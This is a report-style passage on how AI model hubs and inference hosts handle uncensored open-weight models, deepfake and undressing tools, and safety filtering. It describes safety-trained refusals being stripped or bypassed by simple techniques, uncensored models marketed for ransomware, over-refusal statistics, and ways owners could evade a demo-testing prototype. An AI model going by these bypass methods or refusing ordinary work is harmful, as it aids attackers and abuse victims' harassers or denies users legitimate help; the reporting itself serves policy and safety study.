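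In early October, Hugging Face removed an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The uploader had marketed this version for offensive cyber use. The same uploader still has other uncensored models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that people can download after accepting some conditions. In the uploader's own tests, that version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account offers a version described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claim that it produced working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

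The relevant rule bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or generate malicious code. Whether a model breaks the rule therefore depends on what it was designed to do. Advertising cyberattacks on a model's page nearly amounts to an admission of a banned purpose, but saying only that the model never refuses does not.

Even the advertisement is ambiguous, because "offensive security" is also the usual term for attacking a company's systems at its request to find weaknesses. This is a decent defence for a model that finds software flaws, but a much less convincing one for a model whose makers boast about ransomware.

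#### The case for leaving them up

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program for removing refusals, says that doing so only "turns a model into an answering machine". Commercial models refuse many legitimate requests, and a security researcher who asks how a piece of malware works can get the same refusal as a criminal. Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and nobody appears to have measured that share. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who is worried about models with refusals removed, agrees that security professionals find them useful for investigating vulnerabilities.

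GitHub had a similar dispute in 2021. Attackers were already exploiting flaws in Microsoft's email server software when a researcher posted code demonstrating the attack. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code. This angered security researchers, who routinely publish such code once a fix is available. Some suspected GitHub of protecting its parent company.

GitHub then drafted a rule against code that supports ongoing attacks. After consulting its users, it adopted a narrower rule against using GitHub's servers to deliver malware during an attack. Gorwa and Veale predicted that model hubs would soon face the same question. Nvidia's purchase could bring the same suspicion, since Nvidia publishes models on the hub and might one day have to rule on a competitor's.

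#### The case for taking them down

Woodward accepts that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he objects to the scale at which a hub distributes models with the safeguards already removed, which lets everyone else skip that step. He calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, says open-weight models in general now give anyone, whatever their intentions, nearly the best available capability. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the benefits of removing safeguards don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

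Capability matters to this argument because an uncensored model that can't write a working attack is mostly a nuisance. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

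GLM-5.3 is newer and stronger than the models AISI tested. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights by two weeks in August to test it and improve its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reports Anthropic's tests of the released model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results because it sells competing models and keeps their weights private. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability, did so in 56, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026).

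Anthropic's researchers also found that simple techniques bypassed the unmodified GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. When the researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals altogether, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

The results support Kurtz's claim about capability, but they weaken the case for removing only the uncensored copies. If people can usually get past the original model's refusals with simple techniques, a hub that deletes the modified versions and keeps the original does little to limit attackers. The uncensored version is still more convenient, which matters most to people with little skill and to automated attacks, where nobody can rephrase a request.

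Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied to Anthropic on 6 October that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He thought this weakened calls to ban open models, Blanco reports. The lack of attributed attacks is fair evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but a month is a short time, and a model running on an attacker's own computer leaves no records with a hub or inference host. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

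#### Where a hub could draw the line

Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain why refusals are so easy to remove, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would reportedly like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing every safeguard. That would help security professionals, but Hugging Face would still have to decide what to do with the thousands of models it already hosts.

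The October removal is consistent with a rule based on the uploader's stated purpose for a model. Once uploaders of hacking models notice which descriptions get a page deleted, they can evade such a rule by choosing bland names, as the Civitai archivists did.

Hugging Face could instead adopt the kind of compromise that Delangue offered Kilcher. It could leave the files up for people who log in and accept conditions, but refuse to run uncensored models on its own servers or recommend them in its rankings. This would inconvenience casual misusers more than professionals, who can usually cope with a log-in page. Like GitHub's final rule, it would focus on the part of the service that the company can see. It would do little to stop a capable criminal, but deleting the files would not do much either, because other people already have copies.

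### Malware in the files themselves

Hubs are much more systematic about malware. Hugging Face automatically scans every uploaded file for it, and Civitai scans model files too. Some older formats for storing weights can contain program instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may run those instructions when someone opens the model. Scanners look for known viruses and for instructions that a model shouldn't need. Newer formats store only numbers, which removes most of the danger.

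Scanning a model's file works when the evidence is in the file. An uncensored model passes the scan, even if its makers advertise that it can write ransomware, because it doesn't write any until somebody asks. To detect such a model automatically, a hub would have to run it, send it harmful requests and count the refusals. Running the largest language models takes several expensive processors, and the test would show only that the model answers, not what people use the answers for.

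A hub also has a more direct interest in catching malware, because a malicious file can harm the company and its customers. The people harmed by an uncensored model or a celebrity adapter usually have no connection to the hub. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an attacker had broken into part of its systems, starting with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software it uses to process data (Gil, 2026, *Hugging Face*).

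### How model creators respond to rules

Enforcement also affects what people decide to upload. Kang, Lin and Hwang interviewed 19 people in the United States for *Policy or Community?* (2026). The participants make image models, most of them as a hobby, and were shown a guideline based on Civitai's safety rules.

All 19 recognised that models for making child sexual abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people could do harm once released. Twelve wanted platforms to ban models capable of serious harm. Seven objected to strict rules, mainly because they couldn't be confident that their own models were safe. They had built on other people's models without knowing what was in them, and couldn't see what users did afterwards. One had found people using his model to make pornography, which he had not wanted. Another, who makes memes about footballers, thought a ban on depicting real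 people was unfair to him. A third said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences want sexually or politically offensive images.

Seventeen of the 19 participants relied heavily on communities of other creators, mostly on the chat service Discord. Members took these groups' rules seriously, but the rules mostly protected the members themselves. A group might expel someone for copying another member's model. One participant said his group did not strictly enforce bans on models that could cause explicit harm unless a member was affected. Several participants put their group's rules ahead of the platforms' guidelines, which they found too vague to use. They wanted examples of acceptable training images.

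Six creators shared their models only with people they trusted, in private channels that no hub can review but that reach far fewer people than a hub does. They mostly wanted to avoid being copied and to avoid writing the disclaimers that a public release seemed to need, so their choice is weak evidence that strict rules push models into private channels. The Civitai archive is better evidence of displacement, because there the ban came first and hundreds of people then organised to get around it.

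The interviews probably make creators look more responsible than they are. Pilot participants seemed to give answers about responsible development that they thought would sound good, and the researchers changed their questions to reduce this. People who deliberately make abusive models are also unlikely to volunteer for a 90-minute interview with academics. The study is more useful for understanding hobbyists who would follow a clear rule if a platform wrote one.

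### Removals that nobody reported

Journalists write about models that hubs failed to remove. They usually don't report on an adapter that a moderator deletes an hour after its upload, so the known cases probably make hubs look slower than they are. These cases also make outside pressure look more important than it is, because removals that follow news reports are easier to notice than those that follow ordinary complaints.

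Some evidence suggests that hubs also remove models without announcing it. Several models that were still online after Transformer's 2025 article were gone by June 2026, although their uploaders may have deleted some of them. Hugging Face publishes a list of takedown requests from governments and companies, which had ten entries by November 2023. The list seems incomplete, because the Winnie the Pooh model was removed without a published request.

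In a July 2026 letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how many demos and other tools it had identified as capable of making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. Without both numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the company removes most such tools before journalists find them or mainly removes the ones journalists have already found.

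## Outside audits of hubs and hosted demos

Hugging Face does not publish those numbers, so outsiders have tried to find out what hubs offer and how people use it. Academic researchers have mostly searched the hubs' catalogues for models that appear to be made for abuse. AI Forensics, the European non-profit behind the July 2026 audit, also tested the tools and recorded what visitors asked for.

### Counting models of real people

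Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models that depict identifiable people. They had ethical concerns about generating pictures with such models, so they used only the metadata on each model's page (its name, tags, description and download count).

On Civitai, uploaders could tag a model "Celebrity". The researchers collected all 34,439 models that carried the tag by December 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Nearly all seemed designed to make realistic pictures of a particular person, who was not always famous. More than 1,000 also carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some uploaders said they had trained an adapter on as few as 20 photographs, so almost anyone who posts pictures online could become the subject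 of one.

The count depends on uploaders choosing the right tag, but Civitai's later deletions provide a rough check. By December 2024 people were adding almost 2,400 tagged models a month, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, it deleted at least 50,000. Uploaders therefore seem to have tagged most of these models, though by no means all.

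One account had uploaded 975 of the tagged models, nearly 3% of the total, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one. Hawkins and his co-authors suggest that hubs ban the most active offenders as well as deleting their files. That would take less work than finding each new model separately.

The study's best-known figure, that 96% of deepfake models target women, comes from a smaller sample. The researchers searched both hubs for image models with Stable Diffusion or FLUX in their names, removed copies and rarely used models, and manually read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women, judging by their names. Among the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 depicted a woman and one depicted a man.

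The researchers labelled 18% of the models sampled from Civitai as deepfakes (1,884 of 10,191), compared with 4% of those from Hugging Face (197 of 5,158). The comparison is a little unfair to Civitai, because the Civitai sample contained only adapters, the usual format for a model of one person. It is also out of date, since 404 Media later found that volunteers had moved thousands of Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face.

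Hawkins and colleagues think all the Hugging Face models, sexual or not, probably broke the site's rules. They quote its content policy, which prohibits content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", and they found no mention of consent on any of the models' pages. If Hugging Face had enforced that clause as written, its rule on real people would have been nearly as strict as the one Civitai adopted later. Civitai's rules at the time only required uploaders to choose modest sample pictures and didn't restrict what downloaders did with the models.

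#### What a tag or a download can prove

The 96% figure does not measure the share of models that make pornography. Only 14.5% of Civitai's celebrity models carried the tag "sexy", and well under 1% carried a more explicit one. In the sample the researchers labelled by hand, 257 of about 2,080 deepfake models had names that pointed to sexual content, usually because the woman depicted had worked in pornography.

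The researchers suspect that many uploaders hid a sexual purpose because both hubs banned non-consensual sexual images of real people. This is plausible, and the Civitai archivists later did something similar by giving their files bland names. But it makes the evidence hard to interpret, because an uploader who used no sexual tags might be a fan who wants portraits or someone evading the ban.

Download counts are also hard to interpret. A person who downloads a model may use it to make thousands of pictures or none, and nobody else sees how many. Hugging Face showed downloads over the past month and Civitai showed them over a model's whole life, so the two hubs' figures can't be added together. The 14.9 million downloads are good evidence that many people wanted models of real people, but they don't measure how many women were harmed.

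The researchers searched the metadata on both hubs and found no models designed to make photorealistic images of children. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and removing between five and ten such models a month. Hawkins and his co-authors take this as a sign that takedowns can work when a hub looks for the material itself. However, their search would have missed any such model whose uploader hid its purpose.

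### Which video models people use

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked which models people use to make sexually explicit video. They started with ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. They looked through more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most had no usable way to count anything. So they used six Reddit forums, Civitai, and a website that archives Civitai's material to help people get around Civitai's moderation.

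The researchers searched these sites for each model's name and compared the numbers of explicit and ordinary results. Models from Alibaba and Stability AI accounted for 90% of the results on three adult Reddit forums and 50% on three ordinary ones. Alibaba's models accounted for 62% of the explicit video models on Civitai and the archive site.

Alibaba's models also accounted for 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai and 91% of the ordinary ones, so people there seem to have used them for nearly everything. The explicit material did come from very few models, but at least for finished videos this was mainly because those models were popular.

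The method also relies on a large assumption. Kamachee and colleagues could not directly count videos of real people, so they assumed that people make NCII with the same models they use for explicit video in general. Much of that video may not depict real people, and a search result may just be a forum post complaining that a model doesn't work.

Their figures for Grok, whose weights are not public, show that search results can be a poor predictor of abuse. In November 2025 the researchers found that Grok's video generator came up much less often in explicit discussions than in ordinary ones, relative to the open models. Weeks later, people used Grok's image editor to produce as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. The editor is a different feature, but anyone who had used the November figures to decide which company to worry about would have chosen wrongly.

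#### Does cleaning the training data help?

The paper's most useful comparison is between three generations of Stable Diffusion. The researchers believe, as do the Tennessee plaintiffs suing Stability AI, that the company left pornography in the training data for version 1, filtered it out for version 2, and dropped the filter for the next generation, SDXL. On Civitai, three explicit search terms returned at least 179,000 results for version 1, 128 for version 2 and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

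People hardly used version 2 for anything, which partly explains why filtering looks so effective on those numbers. For every 100 ordinary models that people had built on each version, there were 49 explicit ones for version 1, 20 for version 2 and 69 for SDXL. The ratio of explicit to ordinary models therefore fell by about 60% between versions 1 and 2, which is still a large drop. The researchers accept that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may explain part of it.

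If filtering works even half as well as this suggests, a hub could reasonably ask developers what they filtered before it promotes their models. Outsiders struggle to get this information. When Kamachee and his co-authors wrote to the developers of all ten video model families, they received one brief reply.

In May 2026 they also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often serve as code for abusive models, and found more than 29,000 models, mostly on Civitai. This number calls for a lot of caution because one of the words was "realistic". The researchers warn that a single term in a model's name does not clearly show what the model is for.

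Kamachee and colleagues conclude that hubs make the harm worse if they don't look for and remove models designed to produce NCII. In response to the usual objection that people already have copies, they cite research on film and music piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined pirates could still find it. The comparison isn't perfect, because there is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. But many of the people who make such images are teenagers with little technical skill, who may well give up if it takes more than a few clicks.

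### Reading the code of popular demos

AI Forensics concentrated on Hugging Face's Spaces because a hosted demo takes only a few clicks to use. On 25 June 2026, its researchers collected the most-liked demos in 14 categories of generative task, up to 100 in each. They then used GLM-5.2, a language model, to check the source code of the demos that produce images or video for input or output filters written in by the owner.

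Only 3% of the demos showed signs of an output filter, and none had an input filter. The review covered nearly 500 demos, according to Hassan's letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), so about 15 had a filter. Most of those used a checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. It examines the finished picture, and if it detects sexual content, the demo returns a message asking the user to try something else. The checker can't tell a real woman from an invented one, but it is free and already available, so cost is a poor explanation for why so few owners use one.

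The other 97% of demos will not necessarily undress people. A demo that removes the background from photographs of furniture has little need for a nudity filter. Other demos may use a model that was trained to refuse such requests, or one that can't draw nudes because its developer removed nudity from the training data. A demo may also send requests to an outside company that filters them. None of these safeguards would appear in the demo's code.

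AI Forensics acknowledges that GLM-5.2 could also have misread some of the code, but does not report how often it did. But a few errors would hardly change the result. Even if GLM-5.2 had missed as many filters as it found, about 94% of the demos would still have had none.

Some owners probably decided against adding a filter, and others may never have thought about it. Either way, a hub that relies on thousands of hobbyists to add their own safeguards should expect few of them to do it.

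### One request to nine image editors

AI Forensics then checked whether the models behind the demos could make the images in question. It identified the models running the image-editing demos that Hugging Face's default ranking placed highest, then gave each model a picture of a clothed person and a plain six-word request to show that person topless. Seven of the top nine produced the requested image. The original picture was AI-generated, so the test produced no fake nude of a real person.

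The researchers gave each model the same wording and did not try to trick any of them. Rephrasing the request might have produced a nude from the remaining two as well. According to Stan, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, so such results are avoidable.

The researchers chose only nine image editors, from the top of a ranking rather than at random, so the result doesn't establish what share of all Hugging Face's image editors would undress somebody. It indicates what a visitor who picks one of the first few results is likely to get, which is arguably more important. A hub that wanted to reduce harm quickly could start with those nine.

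It is unclear whether the researchers tested the models or the demos. Their own report describes prompting the models, while Hassan's letter, relying on a WIRED article, describes a test of the demos. If the researchers ran the models separately, they would have missed any filters that the demos' owners had added, but this probably makes little difference because so few owners had added one.

### A decoy that made nothing

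For its last experiment, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing demos on Hugging Face. Visitors could upload a picture and type what they wanted changed, but the demos only recorded the request and returned an ordinary error message. After a week, the researchers had 1,081 different requests in 33 languages.

The researchers sorted the requests with Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that can interpret images and text, and checked some of its decisions by hand. The study reports its results mainly as percentages of percentages, so the table converts them into approximate numbers.

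| Type of request | Share reported | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All different requests | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person shown | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Seeking to do so to a woman | 95% of those | 622 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

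The 53 requests that targeted a minor make up 4.9% of the total. An August technical note from AI Forensics gives the figure as "up to 4.5%", which would be about 49 requests if it also refers to the total. Neither document explains the difference. Either number is alarming for one week on demos that didn't work, but the count relies on a model's guesses of people's ages from pictures and short descriptions.

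Few of the people in the pictures that visitors submitted to the decoys were recognisable, whereas the catalogue searches found mainly celebrities. The two methods probably detect different habits. Somebody who trains an adapter of an actress expects other people to want it, but hardly anyone would download an adapter of a private individual. A person who wants a fake nude of a private individual can upload a photograph to a demo instead. If this explanation is right, removing every celebrity model from a hub would do very little for most of the people whose pictures were submitted to the decoys.

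#### Who used the decoys?

AI Forensics calls 73% a lower bound because it never advertised its demos as sexual, and demos that do presumably receive a higher share of sexual requests. But most image editors on Hugging Face don't advertise this either, and the decoys could have attracted a different mix of users than those editors do. Someone whose requests other tools have refused has more reason to try an unfamiliar tool than someone restoring an old family photograph, who will probably choose a well-known one with thousands of likes.

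The error message could have distorted the results too. A user who receives an error may change a few words and try again. The study removed only duplicates, so it might have counted each new version as a separate request, and one persistent user could have supplied dozens. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests.

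They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. Some may have been AI-generated, and a few users may have uploaded pictures of themselves. So it is safer to say that users made about 655 requests to undress or sexualise somebody in a picture than that 655 people tried to make NCII.

Even if the decoys attracted three times the normal proportion of sexual requests, about a quarter of requests to an ordinary image editor would still be sexual. Gorwa and Veale's standard of realised use, which means judging a model by how people actually use it, had been hard to apply to demos because outsiders had no record of what visitors typed. AI Forensics says its dataset of Hugging Face users' prompts is the first. The owners of popular demos could produce a much better one, since their tools work and attract ordinary visitors too.

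#### The ethics of the experiment

The researchers deceived their visitors, who thought they were using a working tool. They defend this by saying they did not encourage anyone to misuse the demos, generated no images and collected as little data as they could. In the demos, they told users not to submit personal information or material they had no rights to. AI Forensics also worried that its report would lead more people to the tools, but decided that many users were already finding them and that not publishing would do more harm. It shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback.

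The study's claim that nobody could identify a user from the data is reasonable, but the people in the uploaded pictures might be identifiable. At least some of the records must have included the pictures, since the study describes one of a clothed girl, and a face can identify somebody without any account details. The researchers had good reasons to look at the data, but any stranger can set up a demo in the same way, so people who upload photographs to a free image editor have no guarantee that its owner isn't keeping them.

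### Guides to undressing services

AI Forensics also found articles by Hugging Face users that compared undressing services. The users scored the services on how well the face in the finished picture matched the original and how convincing the body looked, and often compared prices. AI Forensics describes these articles as a shopping guide.

This material is much easier to moderate than a model because a moderator can see what an article recommends by reading it, without running anything or guessing at the author's intentions. The researchers also found undressing demos by searching for those that their owners had tagged as unsuitable for work, a search Hugging Face could have run itself. Filtering every demo may be difficult, but that doesn't explain why staff had left up pages that advertised their purpose.

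### Can Hugging Face filter its demos?

Hugging Face reportedly told WIRED that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. The company has a point, because the owner of a demo can write almost any program. One demo might take a typed request, while another takes a voice recording or a drawing. A single filter for all 1.5 million demos would have to recognise requests and pictures in whatever form each program used.

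In August, AI Forensics replied with a prototype. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a system that visits a demo as a customer would and checks whether the demo will undress the person in a picture. The system doesn't monitor users.

Suppose the system submits a picture of a clothed woman and asks for a nude. One program checks the result for sexual content, and another measures how closely the face matches the original. The system flags the demo if it returns a nude with the same face, but not if the face is different, because the picture then no longer shows an identifiable person. A nudity detector alone would flag the demo in both cases, and would also flag demos that make erotic pictures of invented people, which AI Forensics does not oppose.

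The system can test a demo automatically only if it can send requests in a form the demo accepts. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 image-editing demos trending on Hugging Face used Gradio, a free toolkit for building AI demos. Gradio normally gives each demo a standard interface that other programs can use, so the system could probably test about 46 of the 55 automatically. A person could test the other nine by hand in an afternoon.

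About a week after AI Forensics published its first report, the prototype found several demos that would undress people. AI Forensics takes this as proof that automatic detection is feasible and believes such a system would substantially reduce the risk.

The prototype shows that Hugging Face could find many of the worst demos without inspecting any user's request, and could then switch them off or require their owners to add a filter. That helps with the practical problem, but it doesn't disprove the company's claim that it could not inspect every request and picture.

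#### Where the prototype falls short

Bouchaud and Faddoul admit that the system is not foolproof. Someone has to set a threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as the same person. The system will pass a demo that slightly alters the woman's face if the threshold is too high, and will flag pictures of people who merely look alike if it is too low.

Testing for nudity is also too narrow, because some visitors to the decoys wanted sexualised pictures of clothed women, and a standard nudity detector would miss many of these. The system can't detect fake nudes of celebrities when the user supplies only a name, because it has no original face to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding software that recognises famous people, and note that about 96% of the NCII requests to their decoys involved people who were not public figures.

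The paper doesn't report how many demos the prototype tested, how many it flagged or how often it was wrong, so nobody yet knows how well it would work across a whole hub. The 55 demos were trending ones, and obscure demos might use other toolkits more often. Owners could also evade the test, for instance by recognising the test picture or changing the code after passing, so Hugging Face would have to repeat it without warning. Each run would take some processor time.

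The same software would be less suitable for checking users' pictures as they are made. In a test, the company chooses the photograph and knows that any nude counts against the demo. When a user submits a photograph, the software can tell whether the face is unchanged but not whether the woman consented. It would therefore block a woman editing her own picture as well as a man editing his colleague's. Hugging Face might accept blocking both on free demos, since an adult with a legitimate reason to make such pictures could run the model on her own computer.

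### How Hugging Face and officials responded

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards among developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. Its response attributes the failure mainly to the demos' owners. The lead researcher at AI Forensics replied that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not excuse the company from responsibility for tools it deploys.

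On 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its report, Hassan wrote to Delangue. She asked how many tools had been found and removed, what checks a demo went through before the public could use it, and how Hugging Face dealt with prompts that broke its rules. She also asked for a timetable for closing the gap, how the demo's owner, the model's developer and Hugging Face divided the work of preventing misuse, and how a victim could report a tool used against her.

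Her most pointed question was about Hugging Face's statement to WIRED that filtering was impossible. She asked whether the company had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs and, if so, which specific technical limits had stopped it. If it had never tried, its statement would look more like a prediction than a conclusion from experience.

Hassan asked for answers by 20 August. As the senior member of the minority party on the Joint Economic Committee, she can embarrass a company but can't normally force it to reply. Hugging Face does not appear to have published an answer by early December, although it may have replied privately. It also does not appear to have announced a general filter for demos, a test they must pass, or how many it has removed.

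Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, took the findings to the European Commission, the French regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that receives reports of illegal material online. These bodies have more power over Hugging Face than Hassan does, but none seems to have announced a case against it, even after the EU's nudification ban took effect in December. Euronews' *L’UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026) called the ban a first step against sexual deepfakes.

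The audit could still matter in a later case. Under the DSA, a host can lose its safe harbour once it knows about illegal material, and AI Forensics had told Hugging Face about its findings in advance. AI Forensics had chosen the nine image editors from Hugging Face's ranking on a stated date, so the company should have been able to identify them. AI Forensics says it draws no legal conclusions, and a court might decide that a general warning is not enough without each demo's exact address. A victim's lawyer would probably argue that Hugging Face could have found the addresses in a few minutes.

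## How inference hosts filter, monitor and cut off users

An inference host can filter and monitor use more easily than a hub that runs strangers' demos, because requests mostly arrive in a few standard formats, each with an account key, and the host's own computers produce every answer. The host can filter both requests and answers without needing permission. Some hosts filter for every customer, while others leave it to the customer. Most of what outsiders know about these practices comes from the hosts' own documentation.

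### From request to suspension

Suppose a small company sells a photo-editing app and pays an inference host to generate the images. One of the app's users uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without her clothes.

The host checks the account key, which identifies the app company but not the man using the app. An input filter then examines the request. It is usually a smaller model that scores the request for each kind of forbidden content, and the host blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more abuse but also more legitimate requests, such as pictures for a swimwear catalogue. If the request gets through, the image model may still refuse it if its developer trained it to. If the model generates the picture, an output filter checks it before the host sends it, and can catch a nude even when the man worded his request innocently.

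The host runs these checks on each request while the customer waits. Later steps deal with the customer's behaviour over days or weeks. The host may log requests and pictures, run software that looks for accounts with many blocked requests, and have an employee review a sample. It can then warn the app company, slow down its requests or suspend its account.

Suspension cuts off everyone who uses the app, including people who only wanted to brighten holiday photographs. If the app company attached a code identifying the user to each request, the host could tell the company which user to block.

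### Which controls are on by default

Microsoft runs most of these steps by default, at least for what it calls Azure Direct Models. It hosts these models, which include OpenAI's, in Foundry, its service for building software with AI. According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, filters check prompts and answers in real time, and separate software looks for recurring signs of abuse. When that software finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review.

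Another AI model normally does the first review, and a Microsoft employee does a second if necessary. Employees can open only material that the software has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern, and a team manager must approve access. If a customer's account produces severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may slow its requests or suspend its subscription.

Other models in Foundry get fewer safeguards, and these vary with how the model is hosted. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older version of Foundry, describes two ways to run them. In a "serverless" deployment, Microsoft runs the model and screens requests if filtering is enabled. With "managed compute", the model runs on machines set aside for the customer, who manages them. Anthropic runs Claude on infrastructure that it manages, while Microsoft handles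 identity and billing, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site.

AWS leaves more to the customer. Its Guardrails product is a set of filters that customers configure, and AWS says they can use it with any model, including models that Bedrock doesn't host. AWS makes only a weak commitment to look for abuse itself, writing on its security blog that Bedrock "might implement automated abuse detection mechanisms" to find breaches of AWS's rules or the model developer's.

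These rules can restrict even customers with a legitimate purpose. AWS warns public-sector customers to check each developer's limits on uses such as surveillance and predictive policing before they build anything. Some of these limits are absolute, but a developer may waive others through an approval process.

It is unclear whether DeepInfra, which keeps few records of customers' requests, filters them by default. If an independent host neither filtered nor logged requests, its only safeguard would be the safety training of the models it ran, and anyone could avoid that safeguard by sending requests to an uncensored model, which has had this training removed.

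Routers such as Hugging Face's sit between the user and the host but don't necessarily add a safety check, because the router can identify the user while any filter may belong to the host it selects.

| Step | Azure Direct Models | Amazon Bedrock | DeepInfra | Hugging Face's router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Azure subscription | AWS account | Account key, for direct customers | Hugging Face account |
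| Input and output filters | On | Optional, configured by the customer | Unclear | Unclear; the chosen host may filter |
| Automated abuse detection | On | Possible | Unclear | Unclear |
| Storage of requests | Flagged samples, unless Microsoft grants an exemption | Depends on the model | Generally none | None |
| Human review | Flagged material, with the same exemption | Where the developer requires it | Unclear | No stored text to review |

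All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions. Nobody appears to have published the obvious and very cheap test of sending the same harmful requests to the same open-weight model at several hosts and comparing the answers.

### Why the same model behaves differently at two hosts

Two hosts can download identical weights and still sell noticeably different products. A host may filter requests, and it can also add hidden instructions to each one, such as an order to decline medical questions. Hosts often store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which slightly changes the answers. A customer who sees a refusal can't always tell which of these caused it.

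For open-weight models, the host's filter may well matter more than the refusals trained into the weights. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, simple techniques usually got past those refusals. A host that ran GLM-5.3 with a decent filter would be selling a safer service than a host that ran the same model without one.

Outside tests of closed models also suggest that much of a model's caution can come from the service around it. *RefusalBench* tested how 18 leading models responded to requests about biological research. Requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface had about 21 times the odds of a refusal, and 99.8% of Anthropic's outright refusals were attributed to "safety policy". *RefusalBench* therefore attributes the effect to how the models were accessed rather than to their weights.

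They are probably right, but a model trained to give stock refusals would produce the same uniform pattern. The figure of 21 is also rough, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78 once the researchers accounted for similarity between answers from the same model.

The results of the same test are a reason not to judge a host by how much it blocks. Grok 4.20 was the best of the 18 models at distinguishing levels of risk, but ranked only seventh for how often it refused. A host could also easily raise its refusal rate by turning away biology students.

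A service can also change after its launch. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly sends models 542 biology prompts, which experts have sorted into dangerous, borderline and mostly harmless groups. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026. Most scores barely moved, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the mostly harmless prompts to about 57%. A change to a filter or to the model itself could have caused the jump, and the scores don't show which. Either way, a safety report written at launch would have been out of date.

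#### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company behind Image Lab, launched an index that ranks models by how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with a new one the company developed, which checks whether common techniques can get around a model's refusals.

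The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the first. It includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. For now it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The plan is to add harms that call for more judgement, such as manipulation and political bias, later.

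The test set-up separates the model from the service better than most. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, so any refusal must come from the model. It reaches closed models through their developers' services, where a refusal could come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and it reports the two kinds separately.

Testing open-weight models without filters and closed models with them reasonably imitates what a determined abuser would do, since only open-weight models can be run without filters. But an open model and a closed one with identical training could then get different scores, so people who use the ranking to compare how well two companies trained their models should look at the separate figures first.

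The index is less useful for judging inference hosts because it doesn't test any. Someone buying an open-weight model from DeepInfra learns how the model behaves with no filter, which is the worst case, and someone buying Claude through Bedrock learns how Claude behaves when Anthropic serves it. The index also doesn't yet cover non-consensual sexual imagery, though coverage is planned for a future version.

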